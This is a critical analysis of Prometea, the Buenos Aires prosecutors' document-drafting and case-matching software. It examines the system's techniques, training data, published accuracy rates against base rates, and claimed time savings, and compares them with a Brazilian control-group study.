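# Prometea, the UBA IALAB justice software: its accuracy and efficiency claims and the criticism of automated justice

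## What is Prometea, and is it artificial intelligence?

Prometea is software that drafts legal documents for routine cases and proposes how to resolve them. The Public Prosecutor's Office of the City of Buenos Aires developed it with IALAB, the artificial intelligence laboratory of the University of Buenos Aires law school. Work began in 2017, according to *PROMETEA*, in which the UNESCO Chair at Universidad Nacional del Sur summarizes a development bank's report on the system. The developers present Prometea as artificial intelligence and report a 96% "success rate", their term for the share of its outputs they count as correct. They have since taken it to other Argentine courts, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the Constitutional Court of Colombia.

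Prometea's original cases were fairly modest. The journalist Mendizabal, in *Courts in Buenos Aires are using ChatGPT to draft rulings*, lists four kinds: housing protection, bonuses for public employees, enforcement of unpaid fines, and refusals of taxi licences to people with criminal records. Böhmer, Guillen and Zamarreño (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial en el sistema judicial argentino*, a working paper from the think tank CIPPEC, report that it was used in 658 cases between 2017 and 2020, on housing, labour disputes and the rights of people with disabilities.

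In most of this work the Prosecutor's Office advises the court by writing a legal opinion (*dictamen*) that recommends how to resolve the case. The opinion does not bind the court. According to AmCham Chile's *This AI Startup Generates Legal Papers Without Lawyers, and Suggests a Ruling* (2018), a press article on the chamber of commerce's website, judges either approve the prosecutors' text or reject it and write their own. The article calls these texts "rulings", as does a lot of later coverage, which can easily give readers the impression that Prometea writes judgments. In the office where it started, it drafts advisory opinions. These opinions also come late in a case. Corvalán and Palumbo, in *Inteligencia artificial y trabajo*, place the office at the third instance, so lower courts have already ruled by the time a file arrives.

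### Who built it

In *PROMETEA*, the fullest description of the system in English, Juan Gustavo Corvalán (2020) signs as both co-director of IALAB and deputy attorney general for administrative and tax matters, whose office used the software. He therefore helped to build the system, ran the office that depended on it, and wrote much of what outsiders know about it. Julian Palumbo, his co-author on the paper about work, headed a department of the same Prosecutor's Office.

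A private contractor, ZTZ Tech Group, also had a large part in building Prometea. According to AmCham Chile, Corvalán hired the small company in the summer of 2017 after seeing a program it had made that generated reports on pricing data. ZTZ then consisted of its co-founder Ignacio Raffa, whose previous business made digital card games, and three co-workers. Raffa would not disclose the company's revenues but said building something like Prometea would cost $50,000 to $150,000. *Argentina*, a page from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes ZTZ as the tool's creator.

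Neither Corvalán's paper nor the catalogue entry of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) names the company, ZTZ. The IDB entry lists only public bodies and IALAB as the parties involved. The accounts can be reconciled, because Corvalán describes the design as "co-creation" between AI specialists and the staff of whichever organisation wants the system. Most likely, ZTZ wrote the code, while the office's lawyers supplied the past cases and decided which were alike. IALAB's role in the first version is less clear. *Uso de inteligencia artificial en los procesos judiciales* (Lavin, Cristallo and colleagues, 2024) dates the laboratory's projects from 2018, a year after the contract with ZTZ. IALAB published it jointly with the think tank Fundar, and Corvalán is a co-author.

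### A housing case, from file number to draft

Corvalán describes the working steps in general terms. They cover several subjects, including housing, as when someone has sued the city for housing, lower courts have ruled, and the file reaches the Prosecutor's Office.

A staff member types the file number into a chat window or says it into a phone. Prometea then finds the lower courts' judgments in that case by searching more than 300,000 documents on digital portals. It compares the text with its own database of past decisions, which the team had grouped by topic and subtopic. When it finds a match, it proposes the answer given in the earlier case, on the assumption that the facts are analogous. Corvalán says this takes under 20 seconds. According to Corvalán and Palumbo, the user then answers a series of questions to complete the document. A person checks the result. In the demonstration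 that AmCham Chile describes, Prometea produced a draft on a public housing case with the office's letterhead, fonts and jargon.

Before Prometea, staff looked for an old file on an analogous case, saved it under a new name and typed in the new details. The software takes over the search and the typing. It also proposes which old case to use as a model, which is the delicate step. The program looks for resemblance between texts and does not weigh evidence or interpret statutes, so any legal reasoning comes from the author of the earlier opinion.

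The developers' word for this step, "prediction", is therefore a little misleading. The step produces a draft of the office's own opinion, and Corvalán writes that the prediction rests on "historical responses". AmCham Chile describes it as guessing how the court will rule, but a program that reproduces the office's past answers may or may not predict the court's ruling.

### Four functions

Corvalán divides Prometea into four functions, and they differ a great deal in how much technical sophistication they need.

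The *assistant* is the chat and voice interface, where users can look up laws, search for precedents, calculate deadlines and send notifications. It also alerts them to some data-entry mistakes. *Automation* means producing documents from templates, either with no human involvement or with a person filling the gaps. This is useful, but any competent programmer could have built it decades ago. AmCham Chile gives the example of drunk-driving complaints. Staff once had to enter the same 39 details 111 times, and with Prometea they enter them once per document.

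*Classification* means sorting many documents by content, for instance separating judgments that granted a claim from those that rejected it, even when the judges used different wording. Corvalán calls this the more complex task and attributes it to supervised machine learning. *Prediction* is the matching step in the housing case. Unlike classification, it starts from the document the user is working on and ends in a proposed outcome.

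Corvalán and Palumbo report that the office counted 169 activities in its own work and judged 54 fully automatable, 41 partly automatable and 74 not automatable. The automatable ones were routine, repetitive tasks, such as logging opinions in a tracking table or checking files against delivery slips. Much of the work Prometea took over therefore needed no prediction.

### The techniques in plain terms

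Rule-based automation is software that follows instructions written by people and does not learn from data. A common form is a tree of questions, such as whether there is a signature, whether there is a date and whether the amount is stated. Each answer leads to another question or, at the end, to a template. In supervised machine learning, by contrast, people label past cases with the right answer, and the program adjusts itself to those examples until it can label new cases.

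The term "decision tree" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. In machine learning, a decision tree is a set of questions that the program selects by testing which ones best separate the labelled examples. Lavin and colleagues define the term that way in a footnote, but by their description, people wrote the trees in a version of Prometea for a court in Chaco province that handles debt claims. The court provided a hundred files so that the developers could map its usual workflow, and the developers wrote questions for the clerk about the date, place and signatory of a promissory note. They later merged many of the checks into a single question. Once the clerk answers it, the software produces the payment order and calculates fees and interest.

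Three other terms recur in accounts of Prometea. A *bag of words* is a crude way to turn text into numbers. The program counts how often each word occurs and ignores word order, so "the tenant sued the city" and "the city sued the tenant" produce the same counts. A *topic model* finds sets of words that tend to appear in the same documents, such as eviction, subsidy and shelter, treats each set as a theme, and estimates which themes a given document contains. *Clustering* groups documents by similarity without anyone defining the groups beforehand.

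Lavin and colleagues list topic models and bag of words under supervised learning, but neither fits neatly there. Bag of words is a way of preparing text, and topic models, like clustering, usually need no labels. Someone has to link a topic or cluster to a legal outcome before it can be used for prediction.

Lawyers did much of this work for Prometea. Corvalán explains the process most fully for a later application, traffic-accident claims, where the system had to detect a "rupture of the causal link". This is a finding that something, such as the victim's own fault, breaks the connection between the defendant's act and the damage. Lawyers first read a sample of judgments, extracted common patterns, sorted the cases by their facts and attached a legal result to each group. The team then turned this analysis into code. After a first test, they moved to what Corvalán calls "keyword refinement",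 a back-and-forth in which the system suggests words and phrases and an expert accepts, improves or discards them.

This could be either learning or rule-writing. If a lawyer approves the phrase "fault of the victim" and the program then reports a rupture wherever the phrase occurs, it is following a rule, even if a statistical routine suggested the phrase. The program has learned something if it weighs hundreds of words by how well each one separated the labelled cases. Corvalán's account is consistent with both. He names topic-model classification as the method, but not the algorithm that turns a document's themes and keywords into a predicted outcome.

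### How much data did it learn from?

Corvalán writes that the initial training set contained more than 2,400 judgments and 1,400 earlier legal opinions of the Prosecutor's Office. Press accounts suggest a set about eighty times larger. According to AmCham Chile, Raffa trained the app on some 300,000 scanned court documents from 2016 and 2017, including 2,000 rulings. The Blavatnik School of Government gives the same figures in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support. Mendizabal writes that the team used more than 300,000 rulings and case files.

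Corvalán's paper also gives the number 300,000, but as the size of the archive that Prometea searches for a case's earlier judgments, which does not involve training. The smaller figure is more believable for the part of the system that predicts outcomes, because supervised learning needs labeled documents. The office had 15 lawyers, by AmCham Chile's count, so labeling 300,000 documents would have meant 20,000 per lawyer. The figures for later versions are also far below 300,000. Corvalán reports 400 judgments for the traffic-accident system, and Corvalán and Palumbo report 2,016 for the Colombian one.

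Journalists, or Raffa, probably arrived at the press figure by confusing the whole archive with the part of it the system learned from. The 2,000 rulings in the press version are close to Corvalán's 2,400 judgments. The figure could still have some basis, because topic models and clustering can run on unlabelled text and ZTZ may have used them on the whole archive at some stage, but Corvalán does not mention this. A few thousand documents can be enough to sort repetitive cases on a handful of subjects, but they are a weak basis for anything more varied. Böhmer and colleagues note that each extension of Prometea to new categories of case required retraining and intensive adjustment. In 2024 the developers began replacing Prometea with generative tools, including ChatGPT.

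### Does the label fit?

Corvalán describes Prometea as an expert system that also uses supervised machine learning and clustering. An expert system is a program that stores specialists' knowledge, typically as explicit rules, and applies it to new cases. The IDB entry repeats Corvalán's description almost word for word, so it adds no independent support.

There is a respectable case for calling a system like Prometea artificial intelligence. Böhmer and colleagues count rule-based programs as the first modern form of AI, dating from the middle of the twentieth century, when programmers made machines imitate reasoning by writing out each step. Their definition, which follows UNESCO's, is deliberately broad and includes search, planning and the representation of knowledge as well as learning. Corvalán uses a similarly broad definition, quoting a United Nations document that describes AI as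 a "constellation" of technologies that complement or replace specific human tasks. He includes the document's warning that the term can mislead because it suggests that machines work with the same concepts as people. Prometea easily qualifies as AI under these definitions, but their weakness is that a great deal of ordinary office software does too.

The term "AI" is now used more narrowly. Lavin and colleagues explain that most of the important advances of the past 15 years came from machine learning, so people who announce a new AI application usually mean machine learning unless they specify otherwise. They also stress that much automation involves no AI. Someone who hears that "AI" predicts court cases will picture a program that has learned from data.

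By that usage, the Chaco version of Prometea does not qualify as artificial intelligence. Lavin and colleagues write that Prometea works "essentially" with machine learning, but add in the same footnote that Chaco received only the rule automation, through the chat agent. Elsewhere in the document they still refer to the court's statistics from before "the implementation of AI" and to its judge's wish to integrate AI into debt cases. The charge of overstatement therefore holds for Chaco by their own distinction between machine learning and rule automation.

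For the original system in Buenos Aires, the charge is only partly right. The labelled training set and machine-suggested keywords suggest some learning in classification and prediction, though probably a modest amount. The assistant and the document automation need none. There is no technical description from someone outside the project. Lavin and colleagues take their list of techniques from Le Fevre Cervini (2022), in *Uso estratégico de datos e inteligencia artificial en la justicia. Informe 6*, a report for the development bank CAF, and Enzo Le Fevre Cervini had already co-written a book with Corvalán on AI and work. Corvalán says the system contains no "black boxes", meaning that one can trace every result step by step. This would be easy to achieve in a program built on keywords and rules, and it fits a system with modest learning better than a more sophisticated one. Prometea would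 not be unusual in using simple methods. The OECD (2022), surveying public-sector AI across Latin America and the Caribbean, found that many of the systems in use or on trial rely on "simple but proven techniques".

A short search found no Argentine computer scientist or lawyer who disputes that Prometea is artificial intelligence, though such a critic may well exist. Researchers did object to another Argentine public-sector system, which the province of Salta used to predict teenage pregnancy with machine learning. According to the OECD, they objected that its makers had tested the model on the data they trained it with. Legal writers seem to accept the developers' description of Prometea as AI. Minaggia (2023), in *La inteligencia artificial en el derecho penal*, calls it the first artificial intelligence created in the country. Agustín Mogni, an Argentine lawyer quoted by the Blavatnik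 School of Government, comes closest to playing down the label, though he does not object to it. He describes Prometea as a tool with which prosecutors automate bureaucratic processes and draft basic legal opinions.

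## What do the accuracy figures show?

Published success rates for Prometea range from 73.3% to 100%. The best known is 96%, which Corvalán gives for cases on housing, education and work. The rates come from different tests on different kinds of case, and "correct" does not mean the same thing in all of them. The developers have published enough detail to check the results for only one application, the traffic-accident claims.

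### What "correct" can mean

Suppose a family sues the city for housing and Prometea proposes that the Prosecutor's Office recommend rejecting the claim. Calling that proposal "correct" could mean that the office gave the same answer in earlier similar cases. That measures consistency, and a program that matches new cases to old ones should do well on it, even where the old answer was a mistake. "Correct" could also mean that a prosecutor approved the draft, that the court later ruled as the opinion recommended, or that the law requires that outcome on the facts of the case.

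A proposal can match past opinions and still be legally wrong. For example, if a family has a disabled child and the families in the earlier cases did not, the old answer may be wrong for them. A busy prosecutor might sign the proposal anyway and the court might follow the prosecutor, so a legally wrong proposal would pass on all three of the other measures. To measure legal correctness, someone would have to give the same files to independent lawyers who had not seen the program's proposals, and then compare the answers. The developers do not report such a test.

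### The figures for the original system

Corvalán states the 96% success rate twice in his paper without giving the number of cases, the period or the method, or defining success. He probably means agreement with the office's lawyers, because the program proposes the office's past answers and a person then checks the result. He measures time savings on batches of 1,000 housing opinions. At 96%, a batch of that size would contain 40 wrong proposals for the lawyers to catch.

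Ricardo Scarpa writes in *Prometea: Un Nuevo Paradigma para la Justicia Digital Argentina*, an undated and very admiring account, that the accuracy rate started at 75% and reached 96% by 2018 after trial and error. He does not describe a test. The figures may come from the Inter-American Development Bank, since he lists its reports among his sources and one of his time savings also appears in the UNESCO Chair's summary of the bank's 2020 report on Prometea, but that summary gives no accuracy figures, only time savings.

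A 90% rate also circulates, and its origin is clearer. *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (OECD/CAF, 2022), a survey of Latin America and the Caribbean, reports that prosecutors' decisions matched Prometea's 90% of the time in 149 housing reports prepared with the system. This figure measures agreement by prosecutors who used the software and had presumably seen its proposal before they decided. The survey does not describe any test of its own. It cites a policy database, Argentina's national AI strategy and a newspaper article, so the number probably came from the prosecutors' office.

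The meaning of the 90% figure changed as others repeated it. Böhmer and colleagues give a count of 658 cases and then a "precision rate" of 90%, which reads as if all 658 had been checked. In OECD/CAF, a source they name, the 90% covers only the 149 housing reports, less than a quarter of the 658 cases. The word "precision" also suggests a comparison with the right answer, but the figure measures agreement with prosecutors.

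The 90% and 96% figures are hard to reconcile, since both cover housing cases in the same office. If the true rate of agreement were 96%, prosecutors should have departed from the system in about 6 of the 149 reports, but they did so in about 15. Chance would produce a gap that large roughly once in a thousand times. Either the two figures measure different things or the system did worse in daily use than in whatever test gave 96%. The 90% figure is the better guide because, unlike the 96%, it has a sample and a stated meaning.

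Two other claims report perfect scores. The 2018 press article on AmCham Chile's website reports 33 approvals for 33 drafts. Scarpa writes that in 2018 the City's high court, the *Tribunal Superior de Justicia*, upheld 100% of the recommendations it received in opinions prepared with Prometea. Both may describe the same result, since the article says judges approve or reject the texts. Scarpa doesn't give the number of cases. Because 33 is a small sample, 33 approvals out of 33 are compatible with a true approval rate of about 90%.

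The court's agreement, which Scarpa treats as the real proof that the system works, is weaker evidence than it looks. Lawyers had checked and signed the opinions before the court saw them, so the figure would not include any wrong proposals they caught. Scarpa also says that the program compares each file with patterns in the same court's earlier judgments, and a court will usually agree with an opinion that applies its settled case law, whoever drafted it. We would need to know how often the court followed the office before 2017 to credit Prometea with the result, and neither Scarpa nor Corvalán gives that number.

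Corvalán also reports that Prometea cuts typing errors by 99%, again without a count of errors before and after. A large reduction is believable because, as Scarpa notes, lawyers who copied an old opinion often carried over details from the wrong file. Software that fills in the details from the current file avoids this. But a document with the right name and file number can still recommend the wrong outcome.

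### Why the most common answer matters

A program's success rate means little without the base rate, the share of cases that have the most common outcome. If 90 claims in 100 succeed, a program that always predicts success will score 90% without reading the claims. Software meant to tell cases apart should score higher than that.

Uruguay has used a similar test in practice. According to OECD/CAF, the country bought PredPol, a program that predicts where crimes will happen, and its interior ministry evaluated it in 2017. Half of Montevideo's police stations used PredPol and the other half used an older system of yearly statistical reports. The ministry found no significant difference between the two sets of predictions and dropped the software.

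Nobody has published the base rate for the housing, education and work cases, but it may well be high. Scarpa describes the office's housing cases as following almost identical patterns. If most of them ended in the same recommendation, a rate of 90% or even 96% would be easy to reach, whereas 96% would be impressive if the recommendations split evenly. Readers cannot interpret the figure until the office publishes how its opinions divided.

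### The traffic-accident tests

Corvalán does give the base rates for traffic accidents. The system had to detect whether something, such as the victim's own fault, had broken the causal link. His team found a broken link in 15.2% of 400 files from several Argentine jurisdictions. The share was 29.1% in the Province of Buenos Aires and 9.3% in the City of Buenos Aires, which is a separate jurisdiction. "Not broken" is therefore the most common answer everywhere, by a wide margin in the City.

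In the trial Corvalán describes most fully, the program received judgments that first-instance judges had already written, so the answer was in the text. Staff then read the files and marked each of the program's answers as right or wrong. A "correct" answer therefore means that the program read a finished judgment the way a person did, which is useful for sorting documents. Corvalán calls this task prediction, but it does not involve forecasting what a judge will decide. He also says that the system can show appeal judges whether a judgment fits their earlier rulings, but he reports no test of that.

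The table compares Prometea's results with the score of a program that always answers "no rupture". This comparison and the other calculations that follow use Corvalán's figures, but he did not do the calculations himself.

| Test | Prometea | Always "no rupture" |
|---|---|---|
| First test, before refinement | 81.4% (70 of 86, if these were the same cases as below) | 70.9% (61 of 86) |
| After refinement | 96.5% (83 of 86) | 70.9% (61 of 86) |
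| Trial in the Province, traffic files only | 93.8% (15 of 16) | 93.8% or 100% (15 or 16 of 16) |
| City judgments | 73.3% (189 of 258) | 90.7% (234 of 258) |

#### The 86 cases

Prometea's best result is 96.5% accuracy. It made three mistakes, while giving the same answer in every case would have produced 25 if these cases had the Province's base rate. Allowing for sample size, Prometea's true accuracy on similar cases would be between about 90% and 99%, well above the base rate.

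That holds only if the program had not already been adjusted to those 86 cases. Between the two tests, the team refined the keywords, a process in which lawyers and the system adjust the phrases that signal a rupture. If the program misses a rupture because the judge wrote "the pedestrian's reckless conduct" and no one had listed that phrase, a lawyer adds it and the program gets the case right next time. The score goes up, but the increase is weak evidence of how the program will handle a judge who words it differently. Developers normally deal with this by setting some cases aside before refinement and testing on them only at the end.

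Corvalán does not say that his team tested the program on judgments that had not been used to design it. He writes that the first test covered "the total universe of sentences", which would include the judgments that lawyers had read to design the program. The first score, 81.4%, matches 70 correct answers out of 86. It cannot come from the full set of 400 judgments, since 325 correct answers would give 81.25% and 326 would give 81.5%. This suggests that the team tested the same 86 cases before and after refinement, though other totals would also produce 81.4%. However, Corvalán says that the team analysed "another set" of judgments to improve the rate, so the lawyers may have taken their new phrases from judgments outside the test. Researchers also objected that Salta's system for predicting teenage pregnancy was tested on data used to build it. According to OECD/CAF, the provincial government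 later said it had changed the evaluation data.

#### The trial on 18 files

In August 2019 the developers began a trial in a civil jurisdiction of the Province. They ran Prometea on 18 randomly chosen files and counted 17 correct results, or 94.4%. To his credit, Corvalán prints the result for each file, so readers can see what the figure consists of.

In two of the 17 successes, the program made no prediction but set the file aside for a person to handle because it did not concern a traffic accident. Recognising such files is useful, but it is a different and easier skill than prediction. The other 15 correct answers were all "no rupture", so a program that always gave that answer would have got the same 15 right.

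The one error is hard to interpret because Corvalán's table gives the prediction only as "Casual Link", apparently a misprint for "causal link". If Prometea reported a rupture that was not there, always answering "intact link" would have scored 16 out of 16. If it missed a real rupture, always answering "intact link" would have matched its score. Either way, Prometea did not correctly identify any ruptures in the trial, though finding them was its purpose.

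The files were also unusually easy. At the Province's base rate, 16 traffic cases should contain four or five ruptures, but these contained one at most, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The sample was also very small, and 17 correct out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 74% to 99%.

#### The 258 City judgments

The City test is the largest of the four and the closest to a test on unfamiliar material. Prometea got 189 of 258 right (73.3%), while always answering "no rupture" would have got 234 right (90.7%). With a sample this large, bad luck cannot explain the gap, since Prometea's true rate plausibly lies between about 68% and 78%.

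At the City's base rate, 24 of the 258 judgments contained a rupture. Prometea made 69 mistakes, so even if it missed all 24 ruptures, it also failed to recognise an intact link in 45 other judgments. If every answer was either "rupture" or "no rupture", it reported at least 45 ruptures that did not exist. On that basis, at most about one in four of its reported ruptures was real, which is the proportion if it found all 24 real ones and reported 69 false ones.

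A false rupture is the more worrying mistake for the injured person because, as Corvalán notes, a rupture can take away their right to compensation. The test used past judgments, so nobody lost money, but a court that relied on such a program would receive many wrong suggestions that favoured rejecting a claim.

Corvalán does not analyse the errors, but keywords may partly explain them. Defendants in accident cases often blame the victim, so a judge who rejects that defence still has to write about "the fault of the victim". A program that finds the phrase but misses the rejection will report a rupture.

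A program that always gives the same answer never finds a rupture, so a system with a lower score might still be useful as a filter. In the best case above, a clerk looking for ruptures would have had to read 93 judgments instead of 258 and would have missed none. In the worst case, the clerk would have read 45 judgments and found no ruptures. Corvalán gives only the overall rate, not the number of real ruptures that Prometea found, so it is unclear which case is closer to the truth.

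Corvalán's conclusion wrongly says that the implementation "in the jurisdiction of the City of Buenos Aires" responded with a 94.4% success rate. That figure comes from the 18-file trial in the Province, and the City result was 73.3%. The error may be a slip, since the names are similar and he warns readers about this himself, but anyone who reads only the conclusion will get a City figure about 21 points too high.

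### The developers' reply

Corvalán accepts that the City rate "must be improved" but considers it very positive because the team had not trained Prometea on City judgments. He expects the rate to pass 90% once Prometea has gone through the same training stages there.

The reply is partly convincing. Judges in different places use different phrases, and a system built on keywords should improve once lawyers have added the local ones. We would therefore expect a drop like the one from 96.5% to 73.3% if the software had learned only one jurisdiction's vocabulary. But then the 96.5% applies at most to courts whose judgments the team had already studied, and each new jurisdiction needs its own training and test. The 90% target is also too low, because the base rate in the City is 90.7%, so a system that always gave the most common answer would pass.

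It is also not entirely clear what the system was trained on. Elsewhere in the paper, Corvalán writes that training used 400 judgments, mainly from the Province and the City. The two statements are compatible if the team kept the City judgments for testing, and he does say that the 400 served different purposes at different times. But if the 400 included the 258 City judgments, only 142 remained for everything else. Setting aside the 86 test cases would leave 56 for both the first sample and the larger one used for refinement. This is possible, but having so few judgments left makes it more likely that the 86 cases were used in the refinement and that the 96.5% is too high.

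The developers do not appear to have published a new test on City judgments after local training that separately counts the ruptures found and the ruptures missed. Such a test would have settled much of this.

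## What do the time savings show?

Prometea very probably made routine documents faster to draft. The developers report large and mostly believable time savings in drafting, but people often repeat these figures as if they showed how long court cases last. The evidence from Buenos Aires on the length of cases is much weaker.

### What each figure measures

The table gives the main figures. Those for the batch of 1,000 housing opinions, the tax rulings, the civil registry and the Inter-American Court come from Corvalán. Those for requests for trial and housing cases with third parties come from the Inter-American Development Bank's 2020 report, as the UNESCO Chair summarizes it. The monthly case count comes from OECD/CAF. The bank says procurement documents took 90 minutes before Prometea, while Corvalán says they took two hours.

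| Task | Before | With Prometea | What the figure probably measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 housing opinions | 174 days | 45 days | Staff time for a batch |
| Requests for trial | 167 days | 38 days | Staff time for a batch |
| Housing cases with third parties | 190 days | 42 days | Staff time for a batch |
| Procurement document | 90 minutes or 2 hours | 1 minute | Drafting time for one document |
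| Resolution of the Inter-American Court | 1 hour | 4 minutes | Drafting time for one document |
| Tax enforcement rulings | 255 a month | 1,440 a month | Output of documents |
| 6,000 civil registry corrections | 8 months | 2 months | Staff time for a batch |
| Cases handled | about 130 a month | about 490 a month | Rate of output, probably calculated from the first row |

The UNESCO Chair's summary does not specify whether the bank's 167 and 190 days refer to one case or many. They probably refer to batches of 1,000, like Corvalán's housing opinions, because the numbers are so similar and the resulting time per document is reasonable for a lawyer adapting an old one. If one person works eight hours a day, 1,000 housing opinions in 174 days comes to about 84 minutes each, and 45 days comes to about 22 minutes. On the same assumptions, the bank's figures come to 80 to 91 minutes before Prometea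 and 18 to 20 minutes after it.

On this reading, a finished opinion takes about 20 minutes, although Prometea proposes an outcome in under 20 seconds. Most of that time presumably goes on answering the program's questions and checking the draft. Saving about an hour per opinion is still substantial.

OECD/CAF's monthly figures, about 130 and 490 opinions, look like the 174-day and 45-day figures restated. At 22 working days a month, 1,000 opinions in 174 days is 126 a month, and 1,000 in 45 days is 489. The "nearly 300%" rise in productivity often cited with the monthly figures is therefore probably not separate evidence.

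The office also seems not to have handled 490 cases a month. At that rate, it would have finished the 658 cases that Böhmer and colleagues count for 2017 to 2020 in about six weeks. That total is smaller than the 1,000 housing opinions in Corvalán's example, so he or his colleagues probably timed a smaller number and scaled up. His wording allows for this, since he writes that Prometea makes it possible to prepare 1,000 opinions in 45 days, not that the office did so.

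The Prosecutor's Office also does not decide how many cases it receives. Its annual report, *Memoria Institucional 2024* (2025), counts 1,507 cases that the City's high court sent the office for an opinion in 2024, or about 126 a month across all subjects, after several years of growth. At 490 a month, the office would finish a month's cases in just over a week. The 490 could include documents that Prometea produced for other prosecutors, but as a figure for legal opinions it makes sense only as a capacity.

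### Why faster drafting may not shorten a case

Cases spend much of their time waiting, so the effect of faster drafting on a case's length depends on what the case is waiting for. Suppose a housing file sits in the Prosecutor's Office for two months because the lawyers have a hundred others ahead of it. If they draft four times as fast, the queue shrinks and the case may end weeks earlier, even though the opinion took only an hour less to write. But if the file is waiting for a party to reply or for judges to vote, the software saves the lawyer an hour while the family waits just as long for an answer.

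When a third party is brought into a housing case, for example, the court has to notify them and give them time to respond, and a drafting program cannot shorten that period. This is another reason to doubt that the fall from 190 days to 42 refers to the length of cases.

The procurement figure is easier to misread. The UNESCO Chair describes it as the time for "the resolution of a tender process", but Corvalán makes clear that Prometea writes the specifications. Bidders still need time to read them and prepare offers. In *Disposición OAF 32/2026* (2026), an order opening a tender for AI services, the Prosecutor's Office scheduled a compulsory site visit five days after the order was signed and set the bid deadline three days after the visit. A committee then had to evaluate the offers. Writing the specifications in one minute would have saved perhaps two hours of a process lasting more than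 a week.

If the number of cases stays the same, the main benefit of faster drafting is that it frees staff time. Corvalán and Palumbo report that six people in the office moved from routine tasks to new or more complex ones. For example, staff produced digests of case law, and a team helped prosecutors who specialise in gender violence automate how they take complaints. This gain is believable and probably useful, but Corvalán and Palumbo give no figures for the hours saved or the quality of the new work.

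### What a before-and-after comparison leaves out

All of the Buenos Aires figures compare the office before Prometea with the office using it. No similar group of staff kept working without it over the same period, so we cannot tell how much of the change came from the software.

Offices tend to reorganise their work when they introduce new software. Prometea's team first sorted past decisions by topic and subtopic, which would have helped a lawyer find a precedent even without the software. Standard templates would also have saved staff some of the time they spent copying old files. A manager may assign extra or more capable people to a new project, and developers sensibly start with the most repetitive cases. If the old average includes difficult cases and the new one does not, comparing them will overstate how much time the software saves.

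The starting times are also uncertain. Corvalán writes that 1,000 housing opinions took "up to" 174 days, which may be the slowest case rather than the average. He uses the same phrase for 1,000 orders suspending drunk-driving trials, which took up to 110 days by hand, and gives no time for Prometea. Procurement documents have two different starting times, which suggests that at least one is a rough estimate. The uncertainty matters little for a fall to one minute, which is about 99% with either starting time, but it matters for the smaller savings.

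#### The debt court in Chaco

These effects are hard to separate at the Chaco court, which uses a rule-based version of Prometea. According to Lavin and colleagues, a ruling that used to take up to an hour now takes about three minutes, and the court resolves up to 10 debt cases a day instead of 3. But the project also cut the court's forms from six pages to two, which makes them quicker to complete and check even without Prometea. Nobody appears to have timed staff using the new form without the software.

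The figures come from an interview with the court's judge, Marcelo Gauna, who had sought out the system himself. Gauna knows the court's work better than any outsider, but he had reason to want the project to succeed. Corvalán also co-wrote the account.

The figure of 10 a day is probably a maximum. The court receives about 2,000 cases a year, and almost half are debt claims. That is roughly four per working day, so the court could not resolve 10 a day for long without running out. But at 3 a day it would have fallen steadily behind, so even a modest increase in speed could have cleared the queue.

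Another Chaco result is more believable. Lavin and colleagues report that the court now issues its ruling three days after a claim arrives, while similar courts usually take a month. This figure measures part of the length of a case, and faster drafting could well have shortened it because there is little else to wait for. In this simplified procedure, the judge rules directly after checking the claim, and the defendant can object only afterwards. The comparison is still loose because the other courts may have had fewer staff or more cases.

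The result would be hard to repeat in contested cases. Only 2% of defendants in the Chaco debt cases appear in court, and the court rejects 0.5% of claims. A housing dispute in which the parties disagree about the facts involves much more work that a template cannot do.

#### A study with a control group

The Inter-American Development Bank has since published a better study of a different system. In *IA y Productividad Judicial*, Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes (2026) tested a program called MIDAS in the courts of Fortaleza, Brazil. After a judge makes a decision, court staff have to prepare any document it requires, such as a summons or a notice to the parties. MIDAS groups decisions with similar wording so that staff can prepare these documents in batches.

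The study ran from 30 June to 14 August 2025 and covered 62 officials, of whom 37 used MIDAS for some or all of their work and 25 worked in the usual way. To give both sides comparable work, a computer script randomly drew some decisions from each group of similar ones for the officials without MIDAS. The researchers did not assign the officials at random, so the MIDAS group may have included faster workers, although the statistical model was designed to adjust for differences between individuals.

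Officials with MIDAS produced about 10 more documents a day, an increase of 37%. Pierri and colleagues estimate that the time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12. The result held when they adjusted for the type of work and left out unusually productive officials, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 19 documents a day. The result may understate what MIDAS can do, because 22 of the 37 officials used it for only part of their work.

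The documents took longer to appear with MIDAS. The median wait after the judge's decision was six days with it and one day without it. This is partly because urgent decisions went mostly to the officials without MIDAS, but for decisions of normal priority the wait was still six days with it and two without. The wait was probably longer because a batch has to build up before anyone can process it. Pierri and colleagues give this as the reason for keeping urgent decisions out of MIDAS, and it should apply to other decisions too. Time savings for staff are therefore a poor guide to the length of cases, since staff became more productive while the typical document arrived later.

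The study could not show whether the backlog fell or the extra documents only created more work for judges, and it did not measure quality. It was not fully independent, because the bank helps to finance the courts' modernisation programme and one of the researchers works for the court office that took part. It is still much stronger evidence than anything published on Prometea's speed, because it has a comparison group and reports results unfavourable to the software.

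The 37% gain from MIDAS is not a reliable estimate of Prometea's gain, because the two systems do different jobs. Prometea could easily have saved more, since staff in Buenos Aires were copying old files, whereas the Fortaleza staff already had templates. Still, the comparison suggests that the claim of a near-quadrupling of output needs careful measurement to support it.

### How the figures travelled

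Several respected institutions now repeat the same few figures, which makes the figures look better supported than they are. The office that used Prometea supplied the original data, and Corvalán, who ran it, published some of the figures. The development bank published others in its 2020 report. The bank is the outside body most likely to have timed the work independently, but the UNESCO Chair's summary of its report does not mention any such timing.

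The UNESCO Chair is a university post that carries UNESCO's name, so its summary is not an evaluation by UNESCO. The OECD/CAF survey reports the rise from 130 to 490 cases, but OECD and CAF did not measure it themselves either. Böhmer and colleagues take the figures from that survey and attribute them to "reported data".

Oxford's AI Justice Atlas, the project behind the Blavatnik School of Government page on Argentina, combines figures from several of these sources and contains no measurements of its own. It also changes the meaning of the bank's figures for requests for trial, presenting 167 and 38 days as the time taken to resolve "cases requiring trial". A request for trial is a document that a prosecutor writes before the trial. A reader of the Atlas would reasonably conclude that Prometea cut the length of such cases by 77%, but the bank's figures do not establish this.

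Some of the Atlas's other figures are old. It reports 33 approved drafts and 84 pending cases "so far", although the press had already reported the 33 approvals in 2018. The website Best Practice AI gives both numbers in nearly the same words in its case study *The Public Prosecutor's Office of the City of Buenos Aires automates about 50%…*. It also claims that the office can finish six months of cases in six weeks, which is probably the same 174 and 45 days read as calendar days.

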